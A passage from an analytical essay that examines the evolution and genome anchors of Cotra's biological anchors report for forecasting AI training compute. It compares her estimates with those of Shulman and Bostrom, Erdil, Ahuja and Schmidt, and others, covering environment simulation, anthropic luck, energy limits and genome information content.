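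1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal = 1e41 FLOP

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to the time when animals split from other complex life, around 600 million years ago. That is 1.9e16 seconds, which she rounded to 1e16.

The 1e21 animals are nematodes, a group of small worms. Estimates of how many are alive at once run from 1e20 to 1e22. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses. Cotra assumed that a nematode performs 10,000 FLOP/s, a little more than one operation per synapse per second, which gives a total of about 1e25 FLOP/s for all nematodes.

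Human brains add very little to an estimate based on nematodes. The 7 billion people alive when Cotra wrote performed about 7e24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the nematodes, but a population that large is very recent. Before farming there were fewer than ten million people, whose brains together performed about 1e22 FLOP/s. A human brain performs 1e11 times as much computation as a worm's, but there were 1e14 worms for every person. Humans have also existed for only about 300,000 of the 600 million years the estimate covers. All the people who lived before farming account for about 1e35 FLOP, a millionth of the total.

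Cotra used living nematodes, which are our distant cousins rather than our ancestors, as a stand-in for the typical animal of the past. She counted every animal, whether or not it was on the line that led to people. This gives a high estimate of the compute used in the search for human intelligence, though the other animals did matter as prey, predators and competitors.

The length of time is the best known of the three numbers and is probably accurate to within a factor of two or three. The number of animals could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The compute per animal adds the most uncertainty, because nobody knows how many operations it takes to reproduce what a synapse does. With Carlsmith's ranges for how often synapses fire and how many operations each signal takes, a nematode's 7,500 synapses would need between 750 and 1.5 million FLOP/s. Taking the number of animals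 and the compute per animal at their extremes gives a total between about 1e39 and 1e44 FLOP.

Cotra then converted the total into an estimate of what engineers would need. For the lifetime anchor, she had multiplied the biological figure by 1,000. For evolution, she left the median at 1e41 but gave the distribution a long tail of smaller amounts, because she could think of straightforward ways to do better than natural selection.

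She had several reasons for not shifting the median. She might have undercounted, since she ignored the forerunners of neurons, and simulating the simplest animals' DNA might take more compute than simulating their nerves. She admitted that leaving the median in place was a "fudge" to make up for this. Moving it down by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long-horizon network anchor, at 1e38. That would be strange, because the evolution anchor is meant to describe a world in which human-designed training methods work worse than the network anchors assume.

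### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom made a similar estimate for a different purpose in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), eight years before Cotra. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to do the same before long. One version of the argument relies on genetic algorithms, programs that imitate natural selection by varying a population of candidates and keeping the best. Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast a computer would have to be to repeat evolution this way.

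"How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates how many neurons are alive at once and how much compute it would take to simulate each one. About 1e19 insects are alive at any time, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly (1e5), insects would have 1e24 in total. The paper multiplies this by ten to include all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and a model of its electrical behavior takes 1.2 million. Modelling the neuron's separate compartments would take another 1,000 to 10,000 times more, while models that treat groups of neurons as a unit could take 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple model.

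| | Cotra | Shulman and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at once | 1e21 nematodes | 1e25 neurons |
| Compute for each | 1e4 FLOP/s | 1 to 1e10 FLOP/s |
| Time | 1e16 seconds | 3e16 seconds (a billion years) |
| Total | 1e41 FLOP | 3e41 to 3e51 FLOP |

The range in the last cell is converted from the published one, 1e31 to 1e44 FLOPS, which is the speed a computer would need to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. A year has about 3e7 seconds, so the total is 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP. Cotra's 1e41 is near the bottom of that range, though a reader who mistakes the published speeds for totals would place it near the top.

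The published low end also looks like a mistake. Even at 1 FLOP/s per neuron, simulating 1e25 neurons over a billion years requires a speed of 1e34 FLOPS, not 1e31. With that correction, Cotra's figure is slightly below the whole published range.

With the simple model of 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's method gives 3e44 FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's total of 1e41. Their neuron count is about 30 times higher, since Cotra's 1e21 nematodes would have 3e23 neurons at the 302 found in *C. elegans*. Their compute per neuron is also about 30 times higher, since Cotra's 10,000 FLOP/s per worm comes to about 33 per neuron. Their longer period accounts for the remaining factor of three. They meant their neuron count to err on the high side, and most small insects have only a few thousand neurons, so a more careful count would close some of the gap. Even so, neither calculation rules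 out a total a hundred or a thousand times larger than 1e41.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that repeating evolution by brute force was out of reach. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 1e16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers had been gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add fifteen orders of magnitude, reaching 1e31 FLOPS. The case for genetic algorithms therefore depended on how much of evolution's work engineers could leave out, and they thought no one knew whether that would save "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude."

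### Simulating the surroundings

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objects that Cotra counted the animals' neurons but not their environment. What a neuron does depends on what the animal sees, touches and eats, so rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animal's surroundings, just as training a program to play Go requires keeping track of the board. Jennifer Lin makes a similar objection and adds that the simulated brains would need bodies with senses and limbs, and that evolution searched through a far wider variety of brain structures than the networks of 2020 allow. She expects the simulation to take a significant share of the total compute but gives no number.

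Reviewing these objections, Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collect some estimates of what a world might cost:

- Running the video game Minecraft for the whole period takes about 5e27 FLOP.
- Running a model of the atmosphere, of the kind used for climate research, takes about 4e29 FLOP or more.
- Simulating every atom takes about 1e60 FLOP. This is a blogger's estimate, and it allows one operation per atom per second for 1e10 people, multiplied by a million to cover everything else.

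The first two would be too small to change the rounded figure of 1e41, while the atomic simulation would take so much compute that the neurons' share would be negligible. Ahuja and Schmidt think one operation per atom is much too few and the factor of a million is arbitrary.

A commenter on Sempere's post estimated how detailed a simulated world could be without noticeably changing the compute estimate. If the nervous systems use 1e25 FLOP/s, the world simulation could use another 4e24. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 1e12 FLOP/s for each 10-by-10-metre square, or roughly one good graphics card. This sounds like enough for fairly detailed physics, but divided among 1e21 nematodes it is only a few thousand FLOP/s each. Giving every worm 1e11 FLOP/s of surroundings would raise the total to 1e48 FLOP.

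Cotra's report gives a reason for leaving out the compute used to simulate environments. In video games, the program that plays and the engine that runs the game use roughly similar amounts of compute, and she didn't expect the compute needed for environments to grow faster than that needed for the models learning in them. Text environments need almost no compute. This reasoning works well for a large model but less well for evolution itself, because most of evolution's total compute comes from animals with tiny brains. A Minecraft world needs 5e11 FLOP/s, 50 million times as much as a nematode's nervous system. Simulating the environment would add relatively little compute only if huge numbers of worms shared it or if the worms needed very little detail.

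Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would resemble nature at all. Engineers could choose an artificial one that rewards abstract reasoning, and programs already learn in mathematical worlds and simple games. Using robots in the real world would avoid the need for simulation but might take millions of years.

Ahuja and Schmidt spent about twenty hours trying to work out the smallest world that would be enough and how much compute it would need, then gave up. They noticed that an estimate based on a smaller world rests on a guess about what might have been enough, rather than on what evolution actually took. I would therefore not treat any single environment figure as a correction to 1e41. The objection mainly weakens the claim that 1e41 covers everything evolution had to work with.

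### Allowing for luck

Anyone who asks how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, whether that happens on one in ten planets with life or one in 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. If evolution usually fails to produce intelligence, repeating Earth's 1e41 FLOP of evolution would usually fail too, and a project might have to simulate many planets.

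How much evidence our existence provides about those odds is a philosophical question, and the two leading answers conflict. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random pick from all observers of their kind. All such observers come from planets where evolution succeeded, so our existence doesn't favor either hypothesis. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also favor hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. Someone who began undecided would then think easy evolution around 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution, almost regardless of the biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom recognize that readers may object to settling an empirical question this way.

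Even under the Self-Sampling Assumption, abilities that evolved more than once are evidence about how hard they were to evolve, since the selection effect only guarantees that they evolved once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use separately from us, and crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. So evolving from a worm to an octopus probably didn't take extraordinary luck. This evidence doesn't show how hard it was to evolve nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom treat as having evolved only once, or to get from intelligent animals to humans. It is also relevant only if octopus intelligence is a kind that evolution could have built on to reach ours.

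Ege Erdil, a researcher who has worked with Epoch AI, tried to estimate the size of the correction in a forum discussion, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. The naive correction divides the compute by the probability of success. If one planet in 1e20 succeeds, this gives 1e41 × 1e20 = 1e61 FLOP. John Schulman, a machine learning researcher, replied that this is far too high, because running many separate searches and keeping the best is much less useful than running one search for longer.

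In economist Robin Hanson's model of how civilizations arise, intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet remains habitable. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all in time T is roughly proportional to T^n. Raising a chance of 1e-20 to near even odds therefore takes a search about 10^(20/n) times as long. With one hard step, the search must be twenty orders of magnitude longer. With three steps the increase is about seven orders, with six a little over three, and with ten it is two. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hanson estimates about six steps, with three to twelve plausible, and that Erdil concludes the correction is at most about six orders of magnitude. Erdil's correction would put the evolution anchor between 1e41 and 1e47.

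Erdil also explains why the correction might be zero. In the same model, successful hard steps look evenly spaced in hindsight, hundreds of millions of years apart. The change from apes to humans took only a few million years, so it can't have been a hard step. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared in the last ten million years, the part of evolution that engineers want to copy didn't depend on luck.

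Cotra counts evolution's compute from the first neurons onward. Any luck in the origin of life or of complex cells came earlier, and an engineer with a computer doesn't need to repeat it. Only hard steps between the first neurons and humans raise her estimate, unless the first neurons contained some trick that today's artificial neurons lack. Shulman and Bostrom consider this possible but not likely.

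All the numbers here depend on the hard-steps model, and Erdil accepts that without such a model the correction could have no limit in an infinite universe. Biologists and astronomers have started to question the model. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, offer an alternative account of how life on Earth developed. If the steps were not improbable, the estimate needs no correction for luck.

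### Limits from sunlight

Erdil has also estimated the total from the Earth's energy supply, without reference to animals. Almost all of that energy comes from the sun, at about 4e24 joules a year. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes at least about 3e-23 joules at 3 kelvin, the temperature of empty space. Dividing the yearly energy by the energy per erasure gives a maximum of about 1e47 bit erasures a year.

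Erdil then reduced this in four steps:

- A FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures (two to three orders).
- Real systems work far above the theoretical minimum (four to five orders).
- Most sunlight does nothing for evolution (two to three orders).
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 (two orders).

The reductions add up to between ten and thirteen orders of magnitude. Erdil's figure of 1e36 FLOP a year includes a reduction of eleven orders of magnitude, and comes to 1e45 FLOP over a billion years.

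This limit is only partly physical, though people often call it a physical limit. Landauer's principle and the amount of sunlight are well established, but the allowances for inefficiency and wasted sunlight are judgements. Without those allowances, the limit would be six to eight orders of magnitude higher.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with human efficiency, assuming that a joule in a person produces more computation than the average joule of sunlight. They calculated this efficiency from the energy the brain uses and, separately, from the energy in all the food a person eats. Their upper limits were 6e40 FLOP for the brain version and about 2e40 for the food version, slightly below Cotra's estimate. Their best guesses were much lower, at 9e37 and 2e37.

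These limits are less secure than they look. A brain that runs on 20 watts and performs 1e15 FLOP/s uses 2e-14 joules per FLOP. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight, or 4e33 joules, would power 2e47 FLOP, several million times their limit. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, must therefore include large further deductions, presumably for sunlight that never reaches a nervous system, and the conclusion depends on them. The two wrote *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* part-time over two months on a mentorship programme, and the forum version carries a warning that it may not be fully fact-checked.

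The energy argument is still a useful check. At a brain's efficiency, Cotra's 1e25 FLOP/s would take 200 gigawatts, about two millionths of the sunlight, so her estimate is well within the physical limit. But the argument limits only what living things computed. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself. For example, a computer needs a great many operations to reproduce a storm, even though the storm doesn't calculate anything. The sunlight limit therefore doesn't answer Sempere.

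### Subtracting the waste

The objections about environment and luck raise the estimate, but evolution was also a very inefficient way to search for intelligence, which lowers it. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and in many habitats the benefits of a bigger brain didn't make up for the extra food and longer childhood it required. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of selection went toward other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been fatal, and it couldn't exploit the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. An engineer could avoid all of this and set tests of gradually increasing difficulty.

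Cotra points out that population sizes were wasteful too. There are 1e21 nematodes because the soil and sea can feed that many, not because a search for intelligence needs them. Fitness was also a noisy signal of intelligence, since a clever animal can easily die in a drought. Nobody has a good way to turn these points into a number. Marius Hobbhahn, who argues that Cotra's anchors lead to dates that are too late, responded by cutting the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3% instead of changing its estimate, according to Ahuja and Schmidt.

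Machine learning results support some cut to the evolution-based estimate. AlphaStar's training run used less compute than one second of evolution at Cotra's rate. She noted that if training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were something like tiny jellyfish. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison for GPT-4, whose final training run used about as much compute as two seconds of evolution. Grok 4's final run used about fifty seconds' worth.

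The comparison is slightly biased against evolution, because language models learn from text written by people, whose ability to reason evolved. A model that learns to reason from a billion worked examples does not have to discover reasoning itself. But image recognition and movement control don't depend on text. Animals were under strong selection for both, and machines had made substantial progress on them by 2020 with a tiny fraction of evolution's compute.

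One participant in Erdil's discussion went further and argued that the anchor deserved no weight because it had failed to predict the success of deep learning. Erdil replied that the figure is an upper bound, not a forecast. He didn't think a decade in which training compute grew by six or seven orders of magnitude was strong evidence that AGI needs less than 1e40 FLOP. This is a fair defense of using the figure as a limit, but it doesn't justify putting 10% of one's probability near 1e41 FLOP, which is a claim about where the requirement lies.

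### What the figure puts a limit on

The 1e41 figure is a central estimate of how much nervous systems have computed, not an upper bound, and could be off by two or three orders of magnitude in either direction. Cotra didn't treat it as an upper bound for AI either. It is the median of her evolution anchor, so half of that anchor's probability lies above it. She put the chance that even this anchor falls short at 10% and would have accepted 25%, but couldn't see how anyone would justify 50%.

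The evolution estimate of 1e41 FLOP is closer to an upper bound on what a sensible project would have to use. Evolution shows that one method works, but as Shulman and Bostrom point out, other methods may also work and may be easier. A project with 1e41 FLOP could also do things evolution never did, such as train a model a thousand times larger than a human brain on far more data than current scaling rules call for. That is about 2e14 times the compute of Grok 4's training run. Cotra argued that experts have little basis for confidence that a run this large would fail, since hardly any of them have had reason to think about one.

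The 1e41 bound holds only if Earth's evolution was not extraordinarily lucky after the first neurons, an environment that takes little compute to simulate can replace the natural one, and somebody can write the search program. Someone who doubts any of these conditions can reasonably put the limit at 1e47 or higher. Even if all three hold, 1e41 may be far more than anyone will need, because researchers may be able to skip most of the search.

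## The genome-sized model as an estimate in between

Natural selection acted on genomes rather than setting the strength of each synapse in an adult brain. Each genome produced a brain that learned most of what it knew during one lifetime. A genome holds far less information than the brain that grows from it, so a search over genomes has far fewer values to set than a search over finished brains. Cotra based one of her six anchors on this difference.

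In her genome anchor, researchers train a model that runs at about the brain's speed but has only about 7.5e8 parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. The model learns during a simulated life and gets a score at the end. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters, and another life begins. The parameters correspond to the genome, and what the model learns during a life corresponds to what a person learns.

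The genome anchor keeps evolution's outer loop but needs less compute, because gradient descent gets more out of each trial. When an animal dies without offspring, natural selection removes its genome, but there is no signal about which gene was at fault. A gradient estimates, for every parameter, whether raising or lowering it would have improved the score. Epoch AI treats this per-parameter feedback as the main difference from the evolution anchor. There is only one genome anchor, compared with three neural network anchors, because feedback on a genome's quality is sparse and so only a long horizon makes sense.

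### Twenty billion lives

The calculation uses the formula from the neural network anchors, training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α. F stays at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, but P falls to 7.5e8. If each data point is a life of one subjective year, H is about 3.2e7 seconds.

- P^α is (7.5e8)^0.8, or about 1.3e7.
- Multiplying by K gives about 2.1e10 simulated lives.
- Each life takes F × H, or about 3.2e23 FLOP.
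- The product is about 7e33 FLOP.

Twenty-one billion lives is about a fifth of the number of people who have ever lived. Evolution went through far more lives, about 1e31 if the typical animal in Cotra's evolution estimate was a worm that lived for two weeks. Each simulated life takes about 3e13 times as much compute as a worm's, but there are so many fewer that the total is about seven orders of magnitude below evolution's 1e41.

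The long-horizon neural network anchor differs from the genome anchor mainly in P, which is 3e14 parameters instead of 7.5e8. Under the same rule, it needs about 30,000 times as many lives.

Nobody could run these lives at human speed. Suppose the model ran 10,000 times faster than a person, so that a year of its life took 53 minutes, and a million copies ran in parallel between adjustments. The search would then take about 21,000 rounds and about two years, and would need a computer about 250 million times faster than Fugaku. Cotra accepted that people could supply only a tiny part of the feedback at that speed.

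The search would produce something like a newborn. Raising it to the age of 32 would take another 1e25 FLOP, which is too little to noticeably change the total. A developer could raise a second one from the same parameters without repeating the search. If compute counts as search when a laboratory can reuse its results without repeating the computation, nearly all of the 7e33 FLOP is search, even though it takes place in what looks like a training run.

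### Why Cotra's median is lower

Cotra reported a median of about 3e33 FLOP, and Epoch AI's summary gives about 1e33. The worked example is only two to seven times higher, but the agreement is misleading because the example sets H to one year, the bottom of Cotra's range. She spread H evenly on a logarithmic scale from one to 32 years. Compute is proportional to H, so setting H to 32 years would make the example's estimate 32 times higher.

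| Length of one simulated life (H) | Training FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1e6 seconds (12 days) | 2e32 |
| 1e7 seconds (4 months) | 2e33 |
| 3.2e7 seconds (1 year) | 7e33 |
| 1.7e8 seconds (5.5 years, the middle of Cotra's range) | 4e34 |
| 1e9 seconds (32 years) | 2e35 |

With H at the middle of her range, the formula gives about twelve times her median. The neural network anchors have similar gaps, because multiplying central values gives the median of the product only if every input's distribution is symmetric on a log scale, and some of hers presumably are not.

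The rest of the gap most likely comes from the amount of data. With lives of 5.5 years, the model would reach 3e33 FLOP with only about 1.7e9 lives, or a little over two per parameter, while the scaling rule with K at 1,700 and α at 0.8 gives 28 per parameter. Cotra assumed one data point per parameter when she tested the anchor on a smaller problem, so her distributions may have put much of their probability on requirements lower than the point estimates imply.

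A rough calculation can test whether two lives per parameter would be enough. The genome's 7.5e8 bytes are 6e9 bits. If each life produced one yes-or-no result, as survival does, and every result gave a full bit of information, 6e9 lives would be enough to pin down one particular genome. That is more than the 1.7e9 lives behind the lower median and less than the 2.1e10 in the worked example. Many different genomes would work, which reduces the number, but real results are much less informative than ideal ones, which raises it. The lower median therefore needs each life to provide considerably more feedback than survival alone, which gradient descent might do.

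Cotra had already raised the estimate tenfold to allow for a model being less efficient than a brain. The same allowance raises compute roughly a hundredfold in the neural network anchors, but only tenfold here because the genome fixes the number of parameters. Without it, the median would be about 3e32 FLOP.

Epoch AI also describes her as shifting the estimate slightly towards more compute, because existing architectures looked nothing like a genome and nobody had yet built transformative AI.

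She made no such allowance for the number of parameters, P. Engineers might well need more parameters than evolution did to describe an equally good learner, but for simplicity she left P centred on 7.5e8, with about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. If engineers needed a thousand times as many parameters, the compute would rise about 250-fold, to nearly 1e36 FLOP.

### Not a midpoint

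The genome anchor lies between the lifetime and evolution anchors, and Cotra's median for it is fairly close to their geometric mean. The geometric mean of 1e24 and 1e41, halfway between them in orders of magnitude, is about 3e32. That is a tenth of Cotra's median, which is close for estimates this rough. The arithmetic mean, 5e40, is not useful here because the evolution estimate determines almost all of it.

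The match depends on which lifetime figure one uses. Cotra's lifetime anchor has a median of 1e28 after her adjustments, and the geometric mean of 1e28 and 1e41 is 3e34, ten times the genome median. Using 1e26 for the lifetime would give about 3e33, but the only reason to choose 1e26 is to get that answer.

Changing the inputs one at a time shows that the two quantities have little to do with each other.

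| Change | Effect on the genome anchor | Effect on the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many worms alive at once | None | Up 3.2 times |
| A genome twice as long | Up 1.7 times | None |
| Simulated lives ten times as long | Up 10 times | None |
| A brain 100 times as fast | Up 100 times | Up 10 times |

The brain's speed is the only input to both, and it moves them by different amounts, so their closeness is a coincidence. A forecaster should not give the genome anchor weight as a compromise between two extremes. Someone unsure how much of evolution's search people can avoid should spread probability over the whole range between the extremes. They should put weight on the genome anchor in particular only to the extent that they believe a genome-sized search would work.

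### How much a genome holds

The figure of 7.5e8 bytes measures the length of the human genome, which has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair takes one of four values, which is two bits, so the genome comes to 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. People sometimes give 3 gigabytes instead, which counts a whole byte for each pair and would triple the compute estimate. Cotra thought the 750-megabyte figure was not very uncertain, though she hadn't looked into it.

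The amount of information in those bytes is harder to estimate. In *How Much Information is in DNA?*, the science blogger Dynomight works through several ways of counting it. People carry two copies of nearly every chromosome, so the DNA in a cell could store about 1.5 gigabytes. But the two copies are almost identical, and much of each consists of repeated sequences. The best general-purpose compression shrinks one copy by about 25%, and Dynomight guesses that the second copy could then add almost nothing, which leaves about 575 megabytes for the pair.

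A genome compresses much further if a program stores only its differences from a reference genome. Two people picked at random share about 99.6% of their DNA, so one person's differences fit in less than 15 megabytes. This is the wrong measure for the genome anchor because it leaves out everything that all humans have in common, which a search that starts from nothing has to find.

Dynomight prefers to ask how short the DNA could be and still produce a person with the same appearance and abilities. He guesses that at least 75% of it could be removed, but not more than 98%. He converts this to between 60 and 750 megabytes, but the calculation counts the two bits per base twice, and the correct range is 30 to 375 megabytes. He says nobody really knows, because biologists can't yet tell what much of the DNA does. About 1% of it codes for proteins. Some of the rest controls when cells make those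 proteins, and some seems to do nothing but get copied. Estimates of the functional share run from about 8%, the share that selection has preserved across mammals, to about 80%, the share that shows any biochemical activity.

| What one counts | Megabytes | Training FLOP with one-year lives |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies, uncompressed | 1,500 | 1e34 |
| One copy, uncompressed (Cotra) | 750 | 7e33 |
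| Both copies, compressed | 575 | 5e33 |
| Shortest DNA for the same person (Dynomight's guess, corrected) | 30 to 375 | 5e32 to 4e33 |
| The 8% that selection has preserved | 60 | 9e32 |
| A tenth of that 8%, if only a tenth concerns the brain | 6 | 1e32 |

The last row is only an illustration, because nobody has a good figure for the brain's share, which Cotra noted a more careful version of the anchor would need. But going from the largest count to the smallest changes the compute by less than a factor of 100, while lengthening the simulated life from twelve days to 32 years changes it by a factor of 1,000. A forecaster could therefore improve this anchor more by studying how long each life has to be than by studying how many bytes of DNA matter.

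A separate objection is that DNA has its effect only inside a cell that can read it. Someone with a small dinosaur's complete DNA probably couldn't hatch one from an ostrich egg, because the genome depends on chemical signals from the egg and the mother. Some of the information needed to build a brain might therefore lie outside the genome. One reply is that a single type of womb can produce all the variety in a species, which suggests that the genome holds most of the information. But this shows only that the differences between people come from DNA, and the womb could still supply a great deal of information that is the same for everyone.

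Very premature babies provide better evidence. Many of them develop normally, so whatever the womb contributes in the last ten to fifteen weeks of pregnancy can't be essential. The cell's machinery could still hold information that isn't in the genome, though much of that machinery consists of proteins that the genome encodes.

### A small genome and a large brain

An adult brain has at least 1e14 synapses. At one byte each, half for the synapse's strength and half for which neighbouring cell it connects to, that comes to 1e14 bytes, about 130,000 times the size of the genome. Patel's objection to Karpathy relied on this kind of comparison. Many people who have replied since accept the arithmetic but dispute what it implies about how much design DNA can carry.

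The first reply comes from computer science, where a short program can produce an enormous output. For example, ten short rules completely describe a certain machine with five states and two symbols. Started on a blank tape, it runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. A genome could likewise produce something far larger than itself.

However, a program of 6e9 bits can produce one of at most 2^(6e9) outputs, no matter how long it runs. The synapses could be in about 2^(8e14) states, so genomes could produce almost none of them. DNA can therefore specify a large brain that is highly regular, such as one that repeats the same circuit many thousands of times, but not one in which every connection is chosen independently.

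Another reply is that a small amount of DNA can have a large effect because its surroundings can supply the details. People learn to fear a particular kind of snake or spider very quickly, often after seeing adults act afraid of it once. The genes seem to supply a rough detector and a readiness to learn, and the community supplies the rest. In principle, genes could even transmit a concept by making parents reliably show it to their children. They could also make a developing brain copy a circuit that learning has already shaped and use the copy for something else.

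These replies make it more believable that 7.5e8 numbers could be enough, but they also add to the researchers' work. The researchers need a decoder that turns the numbers into a working model performing 1e16 operations a second, as a cell and a growing embryo turn DNA into a brain. Cotra's formula doesn't include the compute needed to find that decoder. The simulated world must also contain whatever the compact design depends on. If an ancestor's genes depended on parents who point at snakes, a search in a world without parents would have to find a longer design.

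Byrnes raised a more basic doubt in his comments on Cotra's draft. He pointed out that people learn throughout their lives, so the genome doesn't limit how complex an adult's thinking can be. In his analogy, the genome corresponds to something engineers write, so its size doesn't belong in the formula as P.

He also considered the reading that Cotra intended, in which the parameters stand for the genome and the model's changing internal state stands for the synapses. This answers the objection about learning, since F × H already includes all the computation for a lifetime of learning. But ordinary recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from step to step, usually have more parameters than state, and he didn't think anyone could build one with so much more information in its state than in its parameters.

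Language models have since moved some way in that direction. Patel puts the working state of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 320 kilobytes per token, so a text of 300 million tokens would fill about 1e14 bytes. Reading that text without a break would take two or three years at the pace Cotra assumes. But most of the bytes in the state are redundant, because the model computes all of them from its parameters and a few bytes of text per token. So although a model's state can take up more bytes than its parameters, this doesn't show that the model can store as much knowledge there as a brain acquires.

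### Two ways the anchor could be right

Cotra described two versions of the hypothesis. She was quite sceptical of the first, in which researchers with 2020 methods design a genome-like architecture within about two to five years. A model with 7.5e8 parameters that performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second uses each parameter about ten million times a second, compared with 0.1 to 1,000 times in an ordinary network running at human speed. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is much smaller than the model Cotra expects for transformative AI, has about 90 parameters for every byte of the genome.

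She gave two reasons for thinking this gap would not close quickly. First, ordinary networks have so many parameters partly because researchers build them without needing to know how a brain works. Removing more than 99.999% of the parameters would mean writing much of the solution by hand. Second, networks with fewer parameters need less data, so anyone who knew how to get good results with so few would already have done it and saved a lot of money.

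In the second version, which Cotra found more compelling, the model is an ordinary neural network, and the genome only indicates how much of its training has to consist of whole lives. Her central network has 3e14 parameters and needs about 6.5e14 data points. Suppose 2.1e10 of these, about one in 30,000, have to last a year. The others could be as short as a second, in which case they would take about 7e30 FLOP in total, a thousandth of what the long ones take. The total for all the data points is still 7e33 FLOP.

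This version also explains why the anchor's estimate falls among the network anchors. One year-long data point in 30,000, with the rest very short, gives an average of about 17 minutes, which is the boundary between Cotra's short and medium horizons. She separately described a view on which long-horizon skills, such as learning a new trade over several months, would need 1% or 10% of the data. The genome version needs at least 300 times less than that, on the reasoning that if everything evolution learned from whole lifetimes fits in 750 megabytes, there may not be much to learn at that timescale.

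The weak point is the step from a genome to an ordinary network. A genome is compact, so natural selection had to find compact solutions. Gradient descent on a network with 3e14 parameters doesn't have to, so it might need far more than 2.1e10 examples to learn the same thing.

### The mouse test

Cotra thought that if either version were right, meta-learning should have produced better results by 2020. Her test case was a model that learns to play video games and uses about 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, roughly a tenth of the compute of a mouse's brain. Mice and humans have genomes of almost the same length, so under the anchor this model would have the same 7.5e8 parameters.

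With one hour-long data point per parameter, training takes 2.7e23 FLOP. At her price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that costs about $2.7 million (she gives $2.25 million), compared with about $200 million for an ordinary network of the same speed. Researchers had tried meta-learning in various ways without achieving anything like this, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor.

The test is weaker than it looks, because one data point per parameter is not what her scaling rule gives. At 28 per parameter, the price rises to about $77 million. Nobody in 2020 was likely to spend that on learning video games either. (Readers who check the arithmetic should know that the $200 million example prints 1e11 where the number of parameters belongs. Her result needs 3e9, the figure she gives in the text above it.)

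The compute requirement and the mouse test both depend on the number of lives per parameter, so a forecaster can't consistently accept the lower requirement and dismiss the test. If about two lives per parameter are enough, the anchor's median is 3e33 FLOP, the mouse-sized model would have cost about $6 million to train, and its absence in 2020 counts against the hypothesis. If the model needs 28 lives per parameter, its absence is little evidence against the hypothesis, but the anchor rises to about 4e34 FLOP.

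Language models have since become better at learning from context, but they have many times more parameters than a genome has bytes, so their success is only weak evidence about a genome-sized architecture. It could support the second version, but only if someone knew how much long-horizon data their training included.

### Finding a space to search

The formula for the genome anchor uses values of K and α from ordinary networks, and Cotra warned that gradient descent might not work as well on a genome-like model. Changing one gene can alter a whole brain, so small adjustments to the parameters might have large and erratic effects. Training might take much longer to reach the same quality, or researchers might not be able to use gradients at all. If α were 1 instead of 0.8, so that the data requirement grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the worked example would rise 60-fold to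 about 4e35 FLOP. The same change would raise the long-horizon network anchor about 800-fold, because the effect of α grows with P. Without gradients, the search would be much closer to natural selection, and the anchor would lose its main advantage over the evolution anchor.

Leaving out the compute needed to simulate an environment, the subject of Sempere's post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, is a smaller problem here than it is for evolution. The model needs an environment because every data point is a whole life, and recorded text can't respond to what the model tries. But a Minecraft world uses only a twenty-thousandth as much compute as this model, and a world that used as much as the model would only double the total. If the model needed companions or rivals, copies of it could fill those roles, and each copy's life would also provide training data.

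Lin argues in *Biological anchors external review* that nobody knows how to specify a set of architectures that both contains an AGI and is practical to search. No adjustment to the formula can meet this objection. Evolution had such a set, the brains that DNA can build in a living cell, even before the first neurons evolved. Researchers have many sets that are practical to search, but they don't know whether any of them contains an AGI. The 7e33 FLOP estimate covers the compute for searching a suitable set, which human researchers would first have to describe.

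## Whether human research replaces evolutionary search

Choosing which designs to search is work that people do mostly by thinking, and a compute forecast doesn't charge for thinking. If people could do the rest of evolution's work the same way, nearly all of its 1e41 FLOP would drop out of the forecast. The argument for leaving it out has three steps:

1. Evolution's search found a learning algorithm, which every newborn brain carries.
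2. People can find a learning algorithm of equal value by thought and modest experiment.
3. So a forecast should not charge for evolution's search.

Much depends on whether "of equal value" means that engineers need a system that learns as well as a brain does, or only one good enough to be worth building.

### What the search found

Many animals learn skills their ancestors never needed. Cotra mentions bees, crows and octopuses, as well as dogs that people train over several months to guide the blind or find bombs. Fixed instincts couldn't produce such learning, so evolution must have found a fairly general way of learning.

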